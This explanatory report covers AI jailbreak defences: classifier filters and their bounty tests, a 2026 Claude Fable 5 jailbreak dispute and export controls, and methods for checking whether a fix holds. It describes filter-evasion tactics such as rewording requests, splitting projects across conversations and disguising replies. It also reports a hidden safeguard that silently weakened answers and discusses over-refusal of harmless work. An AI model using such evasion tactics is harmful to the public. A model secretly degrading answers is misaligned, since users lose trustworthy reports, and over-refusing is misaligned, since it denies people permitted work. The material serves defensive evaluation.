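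The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a public chatbot useless. Anthropic then expanded the harmless rules, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the filters. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The new filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so people who work in that field are affected more than the average user.

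By the end of the week-long public challenge in February 2025, four participants had passed all eight levels. According to Anthropic, one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Willison had criticised the earlier contest for setting a single universal jailbreak as the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In nine of the 113 reports, the jailbreak had got answers to more than six questions at half the detail. But the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. They reworded questions to sound harmless or produced very long replies that collected points for general information, so some of these answers would have been of little use to a criminal.

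#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues addressed both the weaknesses and the compute requirements. They first replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the more demanding one had to process only about 10% of traffic. In the final system, a probe on the model's internal signals makes the first check. When an exchange looks suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's.

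The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This definition partly addresses Willison's objection.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost, with the first system at 100 | Share of live traffic refused |
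|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the separate filters, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, prizes and underlying Claude model also changed between some of the tests.

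Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, down from 0.38% in the 2025 version to 0.05%. The final rate is about a third lower than that of the separate filters in the table, and the two intermediate systems had even lower rates. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, a 0.05% rate would still mean up to 5,000 refusals a day, some of them correct.

No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but expert testers outside the contest had found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic has continued to add filters for other subjects, including one it built for Fable 5 in June 2026.

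### OpenAI and Google

In 2025 OpenAI also added a monitor to its o3 and o4-mini models that looked for requests about biological and chemical threats and instructed the model to withhold dangerous advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. Later systems used a fast classifier to identify conversations about biology and a more compute-intensive one to examine them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls that model family's safeguards its most robust yet. They include classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals and pause the reply while a separate check runs, according to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust.

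OpenAI also offers a filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, that a team can change without retraining. It checks each message against a written policy included in its input. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reported that OpenAI first developed this approach for its own use. A team could rewrite the policy within an hour of discovering a jailbreak. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. The model makes sense as a temporary measure while the team retrains a faster filter.

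Google's published work focuses on cost. Kramár and colleagues tested a combination of a probe and a language model on Gemini, and it cost about one fiftieth as much to run as the language model alone. They studied only input filters.

### Can attackers simply adapt?

Every filter described here learns from past attacks or from its builders' guesses about future ones. An attacker can keep changing a method until the filter misses it. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes did little against attackers who adapt, cite research arguing that such attackers may be impossible to stop. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knows how a team retrains its filter could design attacks around the process.

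An attacker can also split a dangerous project into questions that are harmless one at a time. An exchange classifier can recognise the project if the model puts the pieces together in one conversation, but it is much less likely to if the attacker asks each question in a new conversation and combines the answers later. Blocking every such question would mean refusing ordinary students and engineers, so the team would need to look for patterns across an account's requests.

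Defenders reply that a filter can be useful without being unbreakable. Getting past one often makes the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks that break up the request and disguise the reply, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might preserve even more of the model's ability.

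Worse answers matter most in a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model in which every step must succeed. A detailed answer gives a novice a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives a 50% chance. Suppose filters reduce the share of detailed answers from 100% to 60%, and the rest have half the detail. The average chance of completing a step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of completing a ten-step project falls from 60% to 7%.

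The researchers stress that this is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. If the novice can try each step twice, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of completing all ten steps rises to 98% without the filters and 58% with them. Filters therefore protect best against projects in which a failed step is expensive, dangerous or hard to notice.

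The team can also react while attackers are still searching for a jailbreak. Contestants in the Anthropic tests made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Anthropic left its filters unchanged throughout the 2025 public challenge, and participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough. During a real attack, the attacker would have no such grader, and Anthropic could retrain the filters and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Attackers can make the investigation harder by spreading their attempts over many accounts. A team most needs to retrain quickly once someone publishes a working jailbreak, because everyone else can then use it without having to search for one.

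Peng and colleagues think rapid response works best when misuse requires a long series of exchanges or each success does little damage, because the team can then retrain the filter to block the jailbreak before much harm accumulates. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as swearing, before using it for anything serious. If a single chatbot reply could do great harm, retraining after the first success is too late, and the team needs a filter built from written rules before any attack.

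## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: from a jailbreak report to a new filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with broad filters. Three days later, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique but also flagged ordinary programming work more often.

### The launch on 9 June

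Anthropic released one model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, but added extra filters because the model was far better at hacking than earlier public versions of Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

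Fable 5's filters looked for four kinds of request: hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude by training another model on its replies, and work on building frontier AI models. For the first three, the product passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user; Anthropic initially handled the fourth differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the reasoning was that Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to carry out the most dangerous requests. In its launch post, Anthropic added that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. False positives therefore inconvenience users less when there is a fallback, so a company can flag more requests.

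Anthropic flagged a great many requests with Fable 5. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". An attacker who barely gets past the filter should then reach only harmless material. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

A filter with a wide margin is meant to block some harmless answers, and a user who gets one of them anyway has still jailbroken the product. A wider margin makes more of these harmless jailbreaks possible, and outsiders may struggle to tell which jailbreaks matter.

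### What the testers found

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It also had the hacking filters attacked by several groups, with these results:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to some steps of longer tasks |
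| Public contest run with the company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, and jailbreaks on some simpler tasks |
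| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each task | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual filters |

These are good results, but most of the human effort went into attacking a close copy of the defences on a different model. Anthropic also acknowledges that contestants couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model or go back a step after a block, though real attackers can do both.

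The institute's result is the most worrying, since its testers made progress quickly and had not finished when Fable 5 went on sale. They warned against using their speed to compare Fable 5 with other models, because they had to adapt their methods to long tasks in a short time. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

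The tests focused on clear attacks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. But the report that caused the suspension was about work near the border between attack and defence, where a successful bypass is much harder to interpret.

### Complaints in the first days

Within 48 hours of the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced the jailbreak that Anthropic disputed. But the filters were also stopping harmless work for many users. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

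Anthropic anticipated such complaints with early data showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That average is a poor guide to any one user's experience. Because the filters blocked almost all biology, a biologist could expect a fallback in most work sessions, while a novelist might never see one.

Programmers were somewhere in between. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the filters flagged 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the unfiltered model, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The fallback therefore removed about 70% of the unfiltered model's lead over Opus. Everyday programming should set off the filters less often than this test, but the result makes the complaints believable.

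### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic treated the fourth kind of request, work on frontier AI models, differently. When a filter detected such a request, Fable 5 still replied, but the product weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally risky models that might lack comparable safeguards.

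AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said Anthropic had underhandedly taken away his access to a leading research tool. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

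Anthropic had apologised by the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and the company promised to make the safeguard visible. A revised system card on 11 June described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

A serious argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers can use a visible block to find the boundary, rewording a request until the notice disappears. If the product instead gives a worse answer with no notice, they may not realise that they need to try again.

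But innocent users don't realise it either. An engineer might put deliberately weakened code into a product, or a researcher might publish a misleading test of the model. Users can't report false positives they can't see, so the company also loses the feedback it needs to correct the filter. In a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, 0.03% would be 3,000 conversations. The damage to trust extends far beyond those conversations, because once people know that the product sometimes weakens its answers, they have reason to suspect every poor answer.

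The method was also hard to build. Anthropic says early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, but that it resolved its main concerns before launch. A team that wants to keep attackers uncertain can instead log suspicious requests in secret, which doesn't change the answers and still lets the team investigate the accounts later.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive that applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic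 disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a deployer could keep its chatbot running that evening if its software could already switch to Opus 4.8, but not if it had built everything around Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality.

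The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the findings as a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. The company did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

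Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after spending two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. This account mentioned the exploit code, which the first statement had not. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. The company concluded that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models.

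This is strong evidence that the output in the report was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. If researchers try a jailbreak on code with simple flaws, many models will match the result. To learn how much the jailbreak could unlock, they would have to try it on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find.

#### The government's concern

The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so the case for acting has to rest largely on what Anthropic had published. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, and the main protection against public misuse of its hacking ability was a set of filters. The UK institute had already made progress against those filters within days. An official who then learned that a second group had got past them could not safely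 assume that the method would work only on easy flaws. The comparison with other models might have reassured that official, but it came later.

This argument supports a quick investigation, and perhaps a short pause. It is a weaker justification for an order based on nationality, because the jailbreak worked just as well for an American. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns motivated the decision. He noted that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

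Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Was it ordinary defensive work?

Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She thought she was the only outside expert to read it. According to Kahn (2026), she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers who used it.

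In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she went further and argued that the behaviour was not really a bypass. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considered helping with this work the most valuable thing a model can do for security. She argued that developers could not remove the ability without making their models worse at defence. She also expected many foreign and freely downloadable models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 within months.

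Moussouris had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when an international agreement on export controls added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. On 15 June, she and dozens of other security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Fable 5.

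Her experience carries weight, though Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she acknowledged that the colleagues who signed the letter had not seen the paper. Her argument is convincing for the simple flaws in the report but harder to apply to a model that can find serious flaws nobody else has noticed. The model has to locate a flaw to repair it, and an attacker wants to know that location too. The same request may come from someone defending their own code or preparing to attack someone else's, and a filter often can't distinguish the two from the conversation alone.

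Vetting users helps with that problem. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted partners and runs a verification programme for security work on Opus 4.8. But Moussouris expected that most organisations, including those that most need help, would never qualify for Mythos.

### The new filter and the return

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

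As a fix, Anthropic trained a new filter while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. It does not show how the filter performs against altered versions, which attackers usually try next. Anthropic also admitted that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no number, so customers could not tell from the announcement how many more to expect.

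Opus 4.8 is also a curious choice of fallback, because Anthropic says it can find the flaws in the Amazon report and write the same exploit. For flaws that simple, the filter may send an attacker to a model that is equally able to help, though Opus's own safeguards could still block the request. The filter matters more for difficult code, where Fable 5 is much better than Opus, but defenders also lose most there when the filter flags them by mistake.

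Moussouris thought the fix proved her point. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she noted that defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging. She also mocked the biology filter, which had apparently reacted to a question about bee flatulence. She wrote that attackers had carried on with other models while Fable 5 was unavailable. She did not want Anthropic to remove every safeguard, only those most likely to obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs.

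She also feared that other US developers would make their filters stricter to avoid similar treatment. That seems plausible, because developers have now seen that one publicised jailbreak can take a product offline for weeks, whereas wrongly blocking a thousand programmers leads mostly to complaints.

#### What outside testers concluded

According to Anthropic, experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no figures and had an obvious interest in a favourable verdict. If its summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the same department imposed the export controls and its own experts thought highly of the filters in place when it did so.

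Better evidence came four weeks after the return, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research organisation FAR.AI. The testers compared four leading models under identical conditions, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were among the best available, though it does not show that Fable 5 is impossible to jailbreak. The results also make the June suspension look odd, because rivals with much weaker safeguards stayed on sale.

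### Narrowing the biology filter

While Anthropic was widening its hacking filter, it was preparing to narrow its biology filter. At launch, the biology filter had blocked almost every question on the subject, including ordinary ones about health and schoolwork. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people but estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would delay Fable 5 by weeks or months.

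Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the change on 7 August. The company had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Someone who used to get 20 a month would now get about three, if their questions resembled those in the tests.

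The improvement should mostly help people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors and nurses doing clinical work. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic defended the remaining blocks by saying that useful and dangerous research can look alike. Scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that reads only a request for help with such a step can't easily tell whether it came from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic again addresses this by checking who is asking, through a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters.

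The 85% figure measures convenience and doesn't show how safe the new filter is. Anthropic said it had verified that the filter still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often it misses such research. A filter can always reduce fallbacks by blocking less, so a team that announces such a change should publish the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change.

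Anthropic narrowed the biology filter because it had started so wide that it blocked many plainly harmless questions. The company widened the hacking filter because it was responding to a public failure and needed the government's confidence to bring the product back.

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, with new safeguards for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future launches could follow this pattern, because a more capable model is no longer enough if customers still have concerns.

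### A common scale and a new place to report

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common severity scale, which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act. It drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reported the draft in early July.

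By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would get the lowest rating, zero, because it added nothing to what other models could do. Anthropic has just lost its main product for 19 days because of this jailbreak, so it has a clear interest in a scale that rates it as trivial. But Amazon is helping to write the scale, which gives some protection against bias.

The scale would not have settled the dispute on 12 June, because the dispute was about the capability gain itself. Someone would first have had to run the same tasks on other models. A government that wants to use such a scale needs testers who can make that comparison within a day or two, before officials decide.

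Comparison with existing tools has another weakness. When one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, similar jailbreaks of every other model get lower severity ratings. These ratings still accurately reflect the extra danger from any one jailbreak, but they give other developers less reason to fix weaknesses their models share with the poorly safeguarded one.

Anthropic also committed to start deploying temporary defences against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. A new team will watch the main reporting channels day and night. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each fix independently. These promises are voluntary, but they address a failure in June, when officials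 acted on a report before they had Anthropic's analysis of it.

Anthropic also opened a new channel on HackerOne for outside researchers. AI Frontiers describes it as more open than usual. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The channel does not cover biology or other subjects. Anthropic does not pay for reports, so the channel will appeal mainly to researchers who value publication over money.

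In November, Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a common scale with three criteria that closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. The proposal has the advantage of coming from an industry body instead of the company at the centre of the dispute. But it was still only a proposal, and a government could impose export controls whatever score a jailbreak received.

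## Testing whether a fix holds

Anthropic said that Fable 5's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a team needs to try the technique about 300 times and have the filter block every attempt. Teams may be tempted to stop after the first few refusals.

### Why one refusal proves little

A single refusal is weak evidence that a fix holds, because a jailbreak that still works half the time would also often be refused. Larsen checked how often one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the result of repeated sampling. It matched 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Using three replies raised agreement only to about 95% at the higher temperatures.

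Those figures make a fix look more effective than it is. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, a single refusal correctly shows what it usually does, but an attacker can still succeed by trying again. When Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, the model judge found no forbidden output after one try per request, but found it for half of the requests after 100 tries each. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%.

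### What to test before release

Suppose a team has retrained its filter to block the public jailbreak that produced scam messages. Its release test needs five parts, and the numbers here are a reasonable starting point.

| Test | What the team runs | What counts against the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak | The exact input, 300 times | Any success that a person confirms |
| Variants | 100 new versions, ten times each | Any version that works even once, if a person confirms it |
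| Older jailbreaks | Several examples from each past incident | A jailbreak that works more often than before the change |
| Harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak | Several hundred, such as a bank employee asking how scams are worded | More refusals than before the change |
| Ordinary traffic | Recent conversations, where privacy rules allow | More refusals, or noticeably worse answers |

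Each attempt should start a new conversation in the complete product, at the temperature that public users get. If the chatbot can use tools, the team also has to check what it did with them, because Mia and colleagues found cases where the reply looked safe but the actions were unsafe.

The variants must differ from the ones in the filter's training data, or the test will mostly measure what the filter has memorized. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a strict split, in which the researchers grouped each prompt with its rewrites and near-duplicates, then put the whole group in either the training set or the test set. A team can go further and ask someone who has not seen the training data to write some of the variants.

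### The rule of three

If a jailbreak works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after 300 failures, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derived the same limit for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warned against concluding from such a study that the treatment is harmless. The shortcut 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

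| Tries without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate if 5,000 people try once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4,750 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero. But even if a jailbreak fails in all 300 tries, it could still work dozens of times once thousands of people copy it. That may be acceptable for scam messages, but for help with biological weapons, the team should run many more tries and keep other safeguards in place.

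The limit applies only to what the team tested. Three hundred tries of one input are weak evidence about a reworded version. If the team tries 300 variants once each and all fail, the average success rate across such variants is probably below 1%, but one variant in a hundred could still work every time, and attackers would share that one. The test therefore repeats each variant. Ten tries give a 65% chance of catching a variant that works one time in ten.

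A developer can also estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in its tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when the model normally refused. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a line showing how those probabilities rose with the number of prompts, then extended the line to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

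A factor of ten is still a wide margin. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker can write ones that don't. The method is most useful as a warning. If a few variants already come close to working, the team should improve the fix before thousands of people try more of them.

### How the count depends on the judge

Testing a fix requires a way to judge whether each attack succeeded. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the method used. They ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. A small trained classifier gave each reply a risk score. A larger language model checked whether the reply was a refusal and, if not, rated how specific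 and convincing it was.

The scoring methods differed most on attacks that translate the request into a less common language. Across the three models, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 attempts as successes (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the model judge counted four (2.7%). Of the eight attack types, this one ranked first by keyword matching and last by the model judge.

The replies from one model, Vicuna, explain much of the gap. In 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed, it only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal and no help, so a team using keyword matching might spend a week fixing an attack that is of almost no use to attackers.

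No method was always the strictest. An attack based on fictional scenarios had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judge against independent human labels, so the 2.7% is also uncertain.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited both to five replies per request, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%, though they also let it run fewer separate searches. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from Microsoft Research criticised an earlier study for comparing the best of 392 replies from one attack with a single reply from another. A team comparing its product before and after a fix has to give attackers the same number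 of attempts both times.

### Choosing and checking a judge

*SoK* (2026), a study of attacks, defences and judges, compares judges by how often they disagree with people, how consistent they are and how much they cost. Disagreement with people matters most here, and precision and recall measure it. Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge finds.

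In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both on 596 replies that people had labelled. Gao also added a polite refusal to the start of harmful replies that each judge had correctly identified, leaving the harmful text unchanged.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Verdicts that changed to "safe" after the added refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 84% | 97% | 0.4% |
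| Phi-3.5-mini, a general model | 81% | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 94% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general model | 89% | 6% | 88% |

The general models were small, and Gao had not tuned their instructions, so a leading 2026 model would probably do better. But low recall is especially dangerous after a fix, because the team sees no successful attacks and has no reason to look further. If the judge finds only a share r of harmful replies, the team has to divide the limit from the rule of three by r. If the judge reports no successes in 300 tries, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% with Phi-3.5-mini as the judge and 5.7% with Qwen2.5-7B.

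False positives are easier to handle because a person can read all the flagged replies in an afternoon, but there may be more of them than the precision suggests. About 45% of the replies in Gao's set were harmful, and the trained classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the classifier would report about 48 false successes in 300 tries even if a fix worked perfectly. The real number should be lower, because plain refusals are easier to recognise than many replies in that set. Multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, as Gao suggests, is a rougher alternative to reading the replies, and works only if the team measured precision on similar replies.

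Retrying a request makes a false positive more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a judge with a 1% error rate on harmless replies would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks if each request got 50 tries.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for the same HarmBench classifier and three other specialised judges. On a balanced set of replies to attacks, they were on average only slightly better than chance. Part of the difference comes from how the replies were chosen. Gao used replies collected to validate this classifier, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another judge had already labelled harmful, which left out the easy refusals. People considered only 1,437 of those 6,642 replies harmful. Neither result predicts how well a judge will work on a particular chatbot, so the team has to test the judge on its own chatbot's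 replies.

Adding more judges may not help. In the same study, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

A fix can also change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues gave an example of two systems that attackers break on 50% of attempts. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it misses more harmful replies from the first and raises more false alarms on the second, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A new system prompt that makes the chatbot start with a warning could similarly lower the measured rate without stopping more attacks.

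A team can check its judge in four steps:

1. Two people label a few hundred replies from both the old and new versions, without knowing which version wrote each one.
2. The team calculates precision and recall for each version separately.
3. It adds refusals and harmless changes in formatting to some replies, to see whether the verdicts change.
4. It fixes the judge's model, instructions and threshold for the whole comparison.

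If few replies are labelled as successful jailbreaks, the team should add known harmful replies from earlier incidents so that it has enough to estimate recall. It should also avoid using the judge that labelled the filter's training data, since the judge and the filter may miss the same harmful replies.

### Test sets for over-refusal

Researchers have published sets of harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. Two of the best known are XSTest, with 250 prompts that resemble unsafe requests because of sensitive words or ambiguity, and OKTest, with 300. *TERM* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, used both to measure over-refusal.

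These older sets are now too easy for leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran them on six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts (one to seven) and at most 1.7% of OKTest prompts. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer set. A fix could make a chatbot much more cautious while barely changing its XSTest score.

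Jordan's results also show why the team has to test the complete product. On another difficult set, Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts, but the filter had stopped nearly three quarters of those before the model could write a refusal. Keyword matching was unreliable here too. Across all the prompts, including harmful ones, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to two model judges, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, keyword matching gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

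Published test sets mostly contain single English prompts, so they show little about long conversations or other languages. They also don't show how often a product's own customers ask such questions, or whether an answer that isn't a refusal is any good. Another problem is that they end up in training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used parts of XSTest and OKTest to train its monitors, which is legitimate, but a monitor trained that way should do well on the rest of those sets.

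That study also describes a simple way to write new tests. A language model takes an ordinary request and replaces one or two words with an idiom, jargon or other wording that sounds violent or criminal, without changing what the user wants. A team can do the same with its customers' most common questions. The team should also write harmless requests in the style of the jailbreak, because a filter may learn to block the style. In the study, Llama 3 8B refused 15.5% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, while the median model refused 4%.

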